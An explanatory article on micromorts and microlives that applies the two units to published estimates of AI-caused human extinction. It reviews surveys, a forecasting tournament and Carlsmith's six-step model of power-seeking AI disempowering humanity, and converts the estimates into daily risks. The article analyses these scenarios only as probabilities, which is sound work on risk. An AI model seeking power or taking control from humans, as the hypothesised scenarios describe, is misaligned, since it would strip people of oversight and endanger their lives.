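# Micromorts and microlives as units for AI extinction risk

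## What micromorts and microlives measure

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance that a given person dies, from a stated exposure such as an operation or in a period such as a day. A microlife is thirty minutes of life expectancy, about a millionth of what a young adult has left. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, introduced the micromort around 1980 to help people decide about small risks to their own lives. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, proposed the microlife in 2012 to measure the effect of habits such as smoking, which shorten lives slowly. Both units replace awkward decimals with small whole numbers that readers can compare.

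Researchers and forecasters have also published probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause the death of all humans. Such a probability is each reader's chance of dying that way, so simple arithmetic can convert it into micromorts or microlives and allow comparison with the risks of driving, surgery or cigarettes. Whether the conversion clarifies the estimate or misleads readers depends a good deal on what Howard and Spiegelhalter designed the two units to do.

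### Deaths divided by exposures

A risk in micromorts is the number of deaths divided by the number of exposures, multiplied by a million. The United States Parachute Association counted 413 deaths in about 48.6 million jumps between 2000 and 2016, which comes to 8.5 micromorts per jump.

Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, a column for the mathematics magazine *Plus*, worked through several more examples. A general anaesthetic, leaving aside the operation itself, kills about one patient in 100,000, which is a risk of 10 micromorts. To estimate the risk of a day of ordinary life, they took the 18,000 people who died of "external causes" (accidents, murders, suicides and the like) in England and Wales in 2008, and divided by a population of 54 million and by 365 days. This gave a little over 0.9 micromorts a day, which they rounded to one. For trips, they measured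 exposure by distance. Riding a motorbike carries an average risk of 10 micromorts per 60 miles, or one roughly every six miles, and a 420-mile ride from London to Edinburgh comes to about 75. They put the risk of a day in an English hospital at a minimum of about 75 micromorts too, because hospitals reported 3,735 deaths from lapses in safety in the year to June 2009, about ten a day, among some 135,000 people occupying beds.

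A number of micromorts therefore means little without a stated exposure. The commonly used figure of one micromort a day covers only external causes of death. Baseline mortality, the ordinary chance of dying from any cause, was 24 micromorts per person per day in England and Wales in 2012, when 499,331 people died out of 56.6 million. Two writers who compare the same new risk with these two figures will get ratios that differ by a factor of more than twenty, even though both have calculated correctly.

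Baseline mortality also varies enormously with age. *How old are you, really?* (Spiegelhalter, 2016) reports that in the 2010–2012 life tables for England and Wales, the annual risk of death falls below 1 in 10,000 at about age ten. From age thirty, it rises by around 10% per year of age, doubling about every seven years. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts the risk of dying on a given day at age 45 at six micromorts. At 66, three doublings later, the same rule gives between 40 and 50 micromorts.

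| Exposure | Micromorts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Driving 230 miles, UK | 1 | UK road deaths per mile, about 2010 |
| Riding 6 miles on a motorbike, UK | 1 | Spiegelhalter and Pearson |
| One parachute jump, US | 8.5 | US Parachute Association, 2000–2016 |
| One general anaesthetic | 10 | Spiegelhalter and Pearson |
| One day of life at age 10, England and Wales | under 0.3 | Spiegelhalter, from life tables for 2010–2012 |
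| One day of life at age 45 | 6 | Scientific American |
| One day of life at age 66 | 40–50 | Arithmetic from the value at 45 |
| One day of life, average over all ages, England and Wales | 24 | Office for National Statistics, deaths in 2012 |

These values are at least a decade old, and death rates change, so they are useful for little more than order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Howard's unit for a person's own decisions

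Lists of one-in-a-million risks are slightly older than the word "micromort". Wilson (1979) printed a table of them in *Analyzing the daily risks of life*. Howard came to the same scale from decision analysis, the discipline he named in the 1960s, which applies probability and stated preferences to practical choices. In *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, a report to his sponsors at the US Department of Defense, Howard (1980) complained that most existing approaches to life-and-death decisions measured what a person's life is worth to others. He wanted a model that individuals could use on their own behalf or hand to an agent they had chosen.

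The micromort appears in Howard's paper *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard opens by asking what risk one person may impose on another, and answers that nobody may impose a large risk without consent. Most of the technical work concerns how somebody would judge a risk to himself, including the price he would put on it. Howard introduced the unit partly to remind people that such a price holds only for small risks, up to about 1,000 micromorts.

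Howard's worked example used American accident deaths for 1966. Motor vehicles killed 53,041 people, or 270 micromorts per person. Falls came to 100 micromorts, drowning to 28, and all accidents together to 580. Howard used these averages as an imaginary 25-year-old man's estimates of his own risk. E. V. Anderson of the firm Johnson and Higgins, who was in the audience at the original conference, objected that about 90% of people who die from falls are 65 or older, so the average is almost useless for estimating a young man's risk. If only a tenth of the deaths are among the large majority who are under 65, their risk is somewhere near 10 micromorts a year, not 100. Howard agreed, and replied that a person should use the probability he believes describes his own risk, while bearing in mind that everybody thinks himself a better driver than everybody else.

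Howard treated the micromort as a unit of belief, which death statistics inform but do not settle. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Abbas, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on his career, traces his view of probability to the physicist Edwin Jaynes and to Laplace. On this view, a probability expresses what a person knows, not a frequency in the world. Spiegelhalter and Pearson reach the same view about their own figures. The definition therefore allows people to state the risk of an event that has never happened in micromorts. But the familiar figures, such as those for an anaesthetic or a parachute jump, are credible because they are based on counted deaths, and a figure for an unprecedented event would need some other basis.

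Howard was strict about who should use the method. When M. E. Pate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked how he would combine the values of people with different ages and incomes for public policy, he answered, "That's precisely what I would not do." A county health commissioner, A. S. Curran, objected that she constantly had to make such judgements, for instance when asking taxpayers to pay for keeping a solvent out of their wells, but Howard held his position. He did allow for imposed risks if the people exposed to them consented. A company planning a hazardous installation might buy from each neighbour the right to impose, say, 100 micromorts a year, and would have to build elsewhere if too many refused to sell.

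Two later articles applied the unit to medicine. Howard (1984), in *On fates comparable to death*, added the microdisability, a one-in-a-million chance of a stated disability such as blindness, so that a patient could weigh an operation that might cure, disable or kill. Howard conceded that counting in micromorts was a cosmetic change, but added that "we should remember the size of the cosmetic industry." Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, argued for informed consent, with doctors telling patients about risks on a scale suited to small numbers. The article's example is a woman considering a cranial arteriogram, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels in the head, for a suspected malformation. To give her a sense of scale, Howard offered the risk from motor vehicles of 270 micromorts a year, the same figure he had calculated from 1966 deaths.

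In a paper that Howard and Matheson included in the same volume, P. A. Owen and S. B. Engle described a company using this kind of calculation to decide whether to remove asbestos from a plant with 2,000 workers. Leaving it in place would cause about 0.14 expected extra lung cancer deaths per year of exposure, or some 70 micromorts per worker. Motor vehicles would kill 0.6 people a year in a general population of that size, or 300 micromorts per person. The average risk from asbestos was lower, but the analysis also gave a 5% chance of more than 20 deaths, and the managers chose to replace the insulation partly because a hundred deaths were possible. Owen and Engle warned that such comparisons often change with the units, because the same risk can look tiny per person and large as a count of cases.

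Three decades after Howard's paper, the micromort came to be used to explain risk to the public, mostly through Spiegelhalter. After the 2010 column, he and the journalist Michael Blastland used it throughout *The Norm Chronicles* (2013), a book about everyday danger. In the book, giving birth carries a risk of 120 micromorts for a British mother, and a caesarean 170. The unit reached news readers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2021 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* compared a dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, at 2.9 micromorts, with a week's skiing holiday. This was still close to the use Howard had in mind, since the reader could accept or decline the dose. For the infection itself, a meta-analysis that Andrew Levin and colleagues published in December 2020 implies about 100 micromorts for an infected person of 25, 14,000 at 65 and 150,000 at 85. The last two figures are far outside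 the range for which Howard designed the unit.

### Thirty minutes of life expectancy

The micromort is a poor measure of the harm from smoking, which builds up over decades. Scientific American puts a single cigarette at 0.21 micromorts, a small fraction of what a 45-year-old faces on any day, which makes smoking look safer than it is. In *Using speed of ageing and "microlives"*, published in the *British Medical Journal*, Spiegelhalter (2012) proposed expressing the harm of such habits as time lost per day.

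The half hour comes from dividing an adult life by a million. In an *Understanding uncertainty* column earlier that year, Spiegelhalter (2012) pointed out that a British man of 22 could expect to reach 79. That leaves 57 years, which is about 20,800 days, 500,000 hours, or a million half hours. The BMJ article starts at age 35, which matches less closely. At the mortality rates of the time, an average man of 35 in England had 45 years left and a woman 48, or 394,000 and 420,000 hours. Spiegelhalter argued that rising life expectancy made 55 years more realistic. That is 481,000 hours, which is close enough to a million half hours for a unit meant for popular use.

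Epidemiologists usually report the effect of a habit as a hazard ratio, which is the death rate of people with the habit divided by the death rate of otherwise similar people without it. In one American study, an extra daily portion of red meat was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.13. Applied to British life tables from the age of 35 onwards, that ratio shortens a man's life expectancy by about a year, from 80 to 79. People tend to give little weight to a year in the distant future, but a year lost over 45 years is also about a week per year, or half an hour per day. Each extra daily portion therefore corresponds to a loss of one microlife.

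The step from ratio to years rests on a regularity that Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. Adult mortality grows exponentially with age, so that the yearly hazard at age t is roughly

h(t) = B·e^(kt),

with k at about 0.09 in present-day Britain. For people under about 40, remaining life expectancy is then close to

e(t) ≈ [ln(k/h(t)) − ½] / k.

Multiplying the hazard at every age by a constant ratio λ changes life expectancy by −ln(λ)/k, or about −11 ln(λ) years. Raising the hazard by 1% for life therefore shortens life expectancy by around 40 days. The formula also provides a check on baseline mortality. A 35-year-old man with 45 years left must face about 2.6 micromorts a day, rising to 6.4 by age 45, which is close to the six in the table.

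The standard example is smoking, for which Spiegelhalter used a hazard ratio of 2.17 for people who smoke 15 to 24 cigarettes a day. The rough formula gives a loss of 8.5 years, and the full life tables give 7.7 for a man. Those 7.7 years contain about 135,000 half hours, which come to 10 microlives a day over the smoker's remaining 37.3 years. This is the published figure for 20 cigarettes. (Using the original 45 years would give about eight, so the choice of denominator matters when the loss is large.) Each cigarette therefore takes away half a microlife, or 15 minutes. An older, simpler calculation gave 11 minutes, and a fifty-year study of British doctors, many of whom gave up smoking, also gives about 15.

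As a rule of thumb for weaker effects, each 10% increase in yearly hazard takes away about one microlife a day. Being five kilograms overweight takes away one, as does watching two hours of television. The first twenty minutes of daily exercise add two microlives, and a diet with plenty of fruit and vegetables adds four. Since everyone uses up 48 half hours a day just by living, Spiegelhalter suggested picturing a habit as a change in the speed at which a person moves towards death. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day moves at 29 hours a day instead of 24. He thought this would make a distant loss feel immediate, but acknowledged that only evaluation studies could show whether it changes behaviour.

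Howard's framework can also handle slow hazards, and gives much the same answer. In Howard and Matheson's reprint, doubling a 25-year-old man's chance of death in every remaining year, which Howard called roughly equivalent to heavy smoking, cuts his life expectancy by 7.8 years, from 46.2 to 38.4. Howard also corrected the mistaken belief, which microlives can encourage, that lost life expectancy always comes off the end, when people will be too old to enjoy it. The higher hazard changes the whole distribution of ages at death, and some smokers die at 50. An average loss of nearly eight years is compatible with many people losing nothing and a few losing thirty.

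### Survived risks, accumulated losses and averages

A micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, shortens a person's life expectancy by a millionth of the time they have left. For the man of 22 that is half an hour, so one micromort equals one microlife, as Spiegelhalter notes. For an older person with half as many years left, one micromort takes away only about 15 minutes.

Micromorts and microlives behave differently over time, however. A micromort is an acute risk that ends once the person survives it. Spiegelhalter and Pearson compare it to a ticket in a lottery with a million numbers, where the holder dies if the number is drawn and otherwise throws the ticket away. Microlives accumulate, as if a smoker had to keep every ticket he had ever received and enter them all in each day's draw, so a cigarette smoked in 1995 can still kill him in 2030.

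Surviving a risk removes only the micromorts already faced. Somebody who plans a hundred parachute jumps at 8.5 micromorts each faces about 850 micromorts before the first jump, and each safe landing subtracts 8.5 from the total. A small daily risk can therefore add up to a large one over decades, but a daily figure in micromorts does not show how long the risk will continue.

Both units are also population averages, which may not match a given person's risk. The official figure of one micromort per 230 miles is the same for a cautious driver on empty roads and a drunk driver at night. Similarly, nobody can say how two cigarettes affected a particular person. Microlives rest on further assumptions, which Spiegelhalter listed. The hazard ratio has to stay constant for life. The studies compare different groups of people, so part of the gap between smokers and non-smokers may come from other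 differences between them, and giving up a habit may not restore the lost time.

An average can fail to describe almost everyone. Spiegelhalter gives the example of an online calculator, based on data from nearly 500,000 British volunteers, that gave users the age at which people's average risk of dying within five years matched their own. Most of that average risk came from the few people who were already ill. Nearly everybody else had a below-average risk, so the calculator often gave them an age about ten years below their real one. An event that kills all humans would be unusual because advantages such as good health or careful driving would not improve anyone's chance of surviving it.

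## The published estimates of AI extinction

To convert an estimate into micromorts, a writer needs the probability of an event that kills the reader and the period in which it might happen. Few published figures about AI include both. The most quoted are between 5% and 25%, though some forecasters give figures well below 1% and some researchers give figures well above 50%. All are judgements about something that has never happened, and they are often answers to different questions.

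Much of the confusion comes from mixing up extinction with existential catastrophe. Extinction is the death of every human. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could live through the second kind, for instance under AI systems that nobody can ever switch off. An existential catastrophe is therefore at least as probable as extinction. The size of the difference is a matter of opinion, and most surveys have not included a question about it.

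### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. For the third round, in the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. Each respondent got one of three questions at random:

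- How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI systems to cause the same outcome? The median of 661 answers was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
- How likely are future AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? The median of 655 answers was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

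Only the third question has a horizon, and none of them separates extinction from disempowerment.

The answers are also inconsistent. Respondents rated the outcome as more likely to result from losing control of AI than from AI advances in general, which is impossible because losing control is one way AI advances could cause it. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a further question, 2,704 respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst category a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Assuming advanced AI should raise the probability of disaster, but this mean is seven points lower than the mean for the first question,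 which did not include that assumption. Grace and colleagues treat such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and cite a related study in which the public's estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two formats.

A median of 5% also does not show how widely the researchers disagreed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median, so a writer who converts the mean will get a result three times as large from the same survey.

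AI Impacts collected the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the details. The researchers invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake. On the general question, which still set no time limit, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the quartiles at 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the field thinks the danger is at most 1%.

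The doubled median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

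People who repeat these numbers tend to leave out the disempowerment half of the question. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the researchers' median as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". His version omits the possibility that people survive but are disempowered, and it adds a condition that the general question did not contain. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes similar coverage of the 2023 round, with headlines that all reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

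Two smaller polls followed in the autumn of 2026. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. Neither sample is large, and "catastrophe" could mean many things.

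Kauk asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This is weak corroboration at best. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that they were probably repeating what humans had already written.

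### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants for the probability of extinction by a set date, separately from that of lesser disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts. They forecast alone at first, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. Extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000, so any given person would almost certainly die in such an event.

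The median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts, who for this question were specialists in AI. The tournament also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, for which the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Dividing the first median by the second for each group is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected a little under a fifth of such catastrophes to end in extinction, and the experts about a quarter. Both groups may therefore have thought that a catastrophe of this kind would probably leave survivors.

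Months of argument did little to close the eightfold gap between the two groups, so anyone who converts these numbers has to choose which group to believe, and track records have not settled the choice. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The experts did better on AI benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their views on extinction. The superforecasters' underestimate of AI's progress in mathematics is some reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate, though they could be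 wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that it will not kill everyone. Both groups' forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended.

The institute has continued to poll experts, experienced forecasters and the public. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A randomly chosen person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least a tenth of the probability a respondent gives, but the answer does not give the probability of extinction. The article itself concluded that AI will "probably not" kill us all, though the odds remain worryingly high.

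### Statements by researchers and executives

More individuals published estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, claimed that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This includes an event and a time horizon but no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a probability, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

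Hubinger's sentence is unusually precise, but the summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes it. The summary attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the period for human extinction as "this decade". If that means by the end of 2030, the change shortens the horizon from ten years to a little over four and more than doubles the implied risk per day. The body of the article gives his horizon correctly.

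Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*). His statement is weaker than Hubinger's because Hinton was agreeing that 10% was plausible.

Other researchers gave numbers without dates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Both appear in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges the series is not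 representative, because it approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams are overrepresented.

Among executives, the best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Commentators call this his "p(doom)", slang for the probability of disaster from AI. The term has no agreed definition. Amodei gave no date, and an outcome could be very bad without killing any given person.

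Low estimates are less often given as numbers. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the greater danger. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that advanced AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, but gives no probability. Some of the Nordic researchers declined to give an estimate. People who consider a danger negligible have little reason to work out whether it is 0.1% or 0.001%, so a list of quoted figures will overrepresent worried people, and averaging it would be a mistake.

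### Conditions and lesser catastrophes

A conditional figure gives the probability of disaster if something else happens first. Economic models can use such figures as inputs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses as its baseline a 75% probability of catastrophe if companies develop AI at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its lower case uses 25%, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 as the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The paper describes that choice as cautious because Samotsvety's estimate doesn't assume full-speed development, and an estimate that did should be higher.

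Readers face an unconditional risk, so they need the probability of the condition too. For a catastrophe E and a condition C,

P(E) = P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not C) × P(not C).

Suppose someone accepts the 75% risk of catastrophe under full-speed development, thinks such development is 40% likely, and puts the risk otherwise at 5%. Their overall estimate is 30% plus 3%, or 33%. Reporting their estimate as 75% would more than double it.

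Some high probabilities are for events that most people would survive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks from AI and judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophic outcome was, for example, one that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a financial loss may kill no one. This finding is easy to confuse with Hinton's 10% chance that everybody dies, which NDTV quotes a few lines above it.

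### From disempowerment to deaths

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) shows in detail where an estimate does and does not account for deaths. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six claims about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
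|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do not | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
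| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. None of the six steps requires everyone to die. The fifth is about who holds power, and the sixth is a judgement about how much humanity would lose by being disempowered. To reach a figure for deaths, the report would need a seventh step giving the chance that a particular person dies if humanity is disempowered.

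Carlsmith's 5% is a probability of existential catastrophe. Writers shorten that to "existential risk", which newspapers commonly explain as the risk of human extinction, and the 5% is then listed beside Hubinger's figure as though both were probabilities of everybody dying. Converting the 5% directly assumes that the catastrophe would certainly kill everyone, which is a further claim. Some people would defend it on the grounds that AI systems powerful enough to take over permanently would have little reason to keep humans alive, but somebody who thinks that a disempowered person has an even chance of survival should convert 2.5% instead. The AI Impacts question has the same gap, but its respondents never reported how they divided their answer between extinction and disempowerment.

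### Estimates clear enough to convert

| Source | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years from 2023 | 5% (median) |
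| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Potentially within ten years | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years from 2026 | Over 10% |

The 5% in the third row is only an upper bound on the median respondent's estimate of extinction risk, because it also covers outcomes that people would survive. Using Hinton's figure requires assuming that "potentially within a decade" means within a decade.

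The 10% median that AI Impacts published in September 2026 is probably the most repeated number, but it does not belong in the table because it comes from the general question, which combines extinction with disempowerment and sets no date. The yearly risk is more than seven times as large if the 10% is spread over ten years as it is if spread over the years to 2100, and the respondents did not say which period they had in mind.

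## Converting an extinction probability into micromorts per day

Dividing an extinction probability by the number of days in its horizon and multiplying by a million gives an approximate figure in micromorts per day. For a 10% chance over ten years, or 3,652.5 days, the result is 27. This is slightly too low for somebody who is still alive, because it spreads the 10% over every day of the decade, including any days after the catastrophe, when nobody would be alive to face the risk.

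### From a probability to a daily rate

The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet, corrects for this. Suppose the hazard rate is h per day and never changes. The chance of getting through one day is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T days in a row is (1 − h)^T, which for a very small h is almost exactly e^(−hT). Someone who puts the probability of extinction at p is also putting the chance of getting through the whole horizon at 1 − p. Therefore

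e^(−hT) = 1 − p, which gives h = −ln(1 − p) / T.

Multiplying by a million expresses the rate in micromorts, and multiplying by the death fraction f allows for catastrophes that some people survive:

micromorts per day = 1,000,000 × f × (−ln(1 − p)) / T.

The terms have these meanings:

- p is the probability that the event happens before the horizon ends.
- T is the length of the horizon in days, counted from the date of the estimate.
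- −ln(1 − p) is the total hazard that has to build up over the horizon to leave a survival chance of 1 − p. It is always larger than p, but only slightly when p is small. For 5% it is 0.0513, for 10% it is 0.105, and for 90% it is 2.3.
- f is the chance that a given person dies if the event happens, and equals 1 for extinction.

For a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, the formula gives 29 micromorts a day. Spiegelhalter and Pearson describe one micromort as roughly the risk of throwing 20 coins and being executed if they all land heads. A constant 29 micromorts a day is equivalent to about 30 such throws every day for a decade.

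The logarithm makes a large difference only when the probability is large. For a 50% chance over ten years, simple division gives 137 micromorts a day and the formula gives 190. For a 90% chance, the results are 246 and 630. Simple division therefore badly understates the daily risk implied by the most worried researchers' estimates.

Both methods need a time horizon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described a public alarmed by odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for an AI catastrophe. A 20% chance of extinction comes to 61 micromorts a day if it covers the next ten years, but about eight if it covers the years to 2100.

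### Three estimates beside everyday risks

To compare an extinction estimate with the risk of dying on the roads, a writer needs road deaths per person per day. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, projects 36,640 deaths for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Slow Growth Impacts Nation's Largest Counties Hardest* (2026) gives a US population of 341.8 million as of July 2025. Dividing the deaths by the population and by 365 gives 0.29 micromorts a day.

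British roads are much safer. TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation, reports a final count of 1,538 deaths in Great Britain in 2025. ONS's *Population estimates for the UK, England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland* puts the UK population at 69.5 million in the middle of that year, which makes the daily road risk about 0.06 micromorts. (The population includes Northern Ireland and the death count does not, so the true figure is about 3% higher.)

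*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,094,593 deaths from all causes in 2025. This gives a baseline of 25 micromorts per person per day, close to the 24 for England and Wales in 2012. The figure for a general anaesthetic is still the one from 2010, 10 micromorts per operation.

| Estimate | Micromorts a day | Compared with US road risk | Compared with British road risk | Time taken to match one anaesthetic | Share of US baseline mortality |
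|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 | 0.14 | 0.5 times | 2.3 times | 71 days | 0.6% |
| 5% by 2100 | 1.9 | 6.5 times | about 30 times | 5 days | 8% |
| 10% within ten years | 29 | 98 times | about 470 times | 8 hours | 116% |

The first row uses the superforecasters' median and the third uses Hinton's figure. The first two rows count 74 years from 2026. The second row is an illustration, since the AI researchers' median of 5% was for the 100 years from 2023 and also covered disempowerment. Over 100 years, 5% comes to 1.4 micromorts a day. Counting the superforecasters' 0.38% from 2022, when they gave it, would lower the first row's result only from 0.14 to 0.13.

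The highest daily figure is about 200 times the lowest, mostly because of disagreement about AI. The probabilities differ by a factor of 26, and the horizons by a factor of 7.4. Road deaths, by contrast, are known very precisely. The government's *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025* gave 1,556 deaths, and the final count was about 1% lower. Putting the two figures side by side can make the extinction figure look as reliable as the road figure, particularly if it is given to two decimal places when one significant figure is enough for most purposes.

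The extinction risk on any given day is the same at every age, so how it compares with baseline mortality depends heavily on a person's age. Ahmad and colleagues give death rates by age group, and dividing them by 365 gives 0.4 micromorts a day at ages 5 to 14, 3 at 25 to 34, 23 at 55 to 64, and 350 at 85 and over. A risk of 1.9 micromorts a day is therefore about five times a child's ordinary risk of dying, but only about half a percent of the risk for someone aged 85 or over.

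### The timing of the hazard

The formula's weakest assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant. Suppose the whole 10% falls in the second half of the decade, because no AI system before then will be capable of killing everyone. Today's risk is then zero, and it rises to 58 micromorts a day at the start of the sixth year because the same total hazard falls in half the time. The ten-year average is still 29 micromorts a day, which doesn't match the risk on any actual day.

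The chance of surviving the horizon depends only on the total hazard, however it is distributed, so the formula always gives the correct average over the period. It gives today's risk only if the hazard is constant. A converted "per day" estimate is like a yearly salary divided by twelve, which gives the right total even for someone who is paid the whole amount in December.

Over long horizons the timing matters even more. Three people could all tell a survey that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 5% but disagree about when the risk occurs. If the first assumes a constant rate, the chance in the first ten years is about 0.7%. If the second assumes that the hazard starts at zero and rises linearly, the chance in those ten years is only about 0.09%. The third might think that humanity will either lose control of AI within twenty years or learn to keep it safe for good, which puts the whole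 5% before 2046, at seven micromorts a day, and no risk afterwards.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) uses comparable cases to try to estimate the risk from AI, and distinguishes risks per year from risks per event. The chance that an asteroid causes human extinction this year is a risk per year, while the chance that a given asteroid would do so if it hit is a risk per event. Freitas-Groff collects estimates for AI in both forms. Much of the concern about AI fits a risk per event better, because it is about what happens when somebody first builds a system capable of taking over.

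Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds such a system within ten years, and a 12.5% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Multiplying the two gives the familiar 10%. But the risk isn't spread evenly over the ten years. If the system is built, everyone faces 125,000 micromorts at once, on a date that can't be known in advance. If people survive, the danger may be over, whereas under a constant hazard, surviving one year would not make the next any safer.

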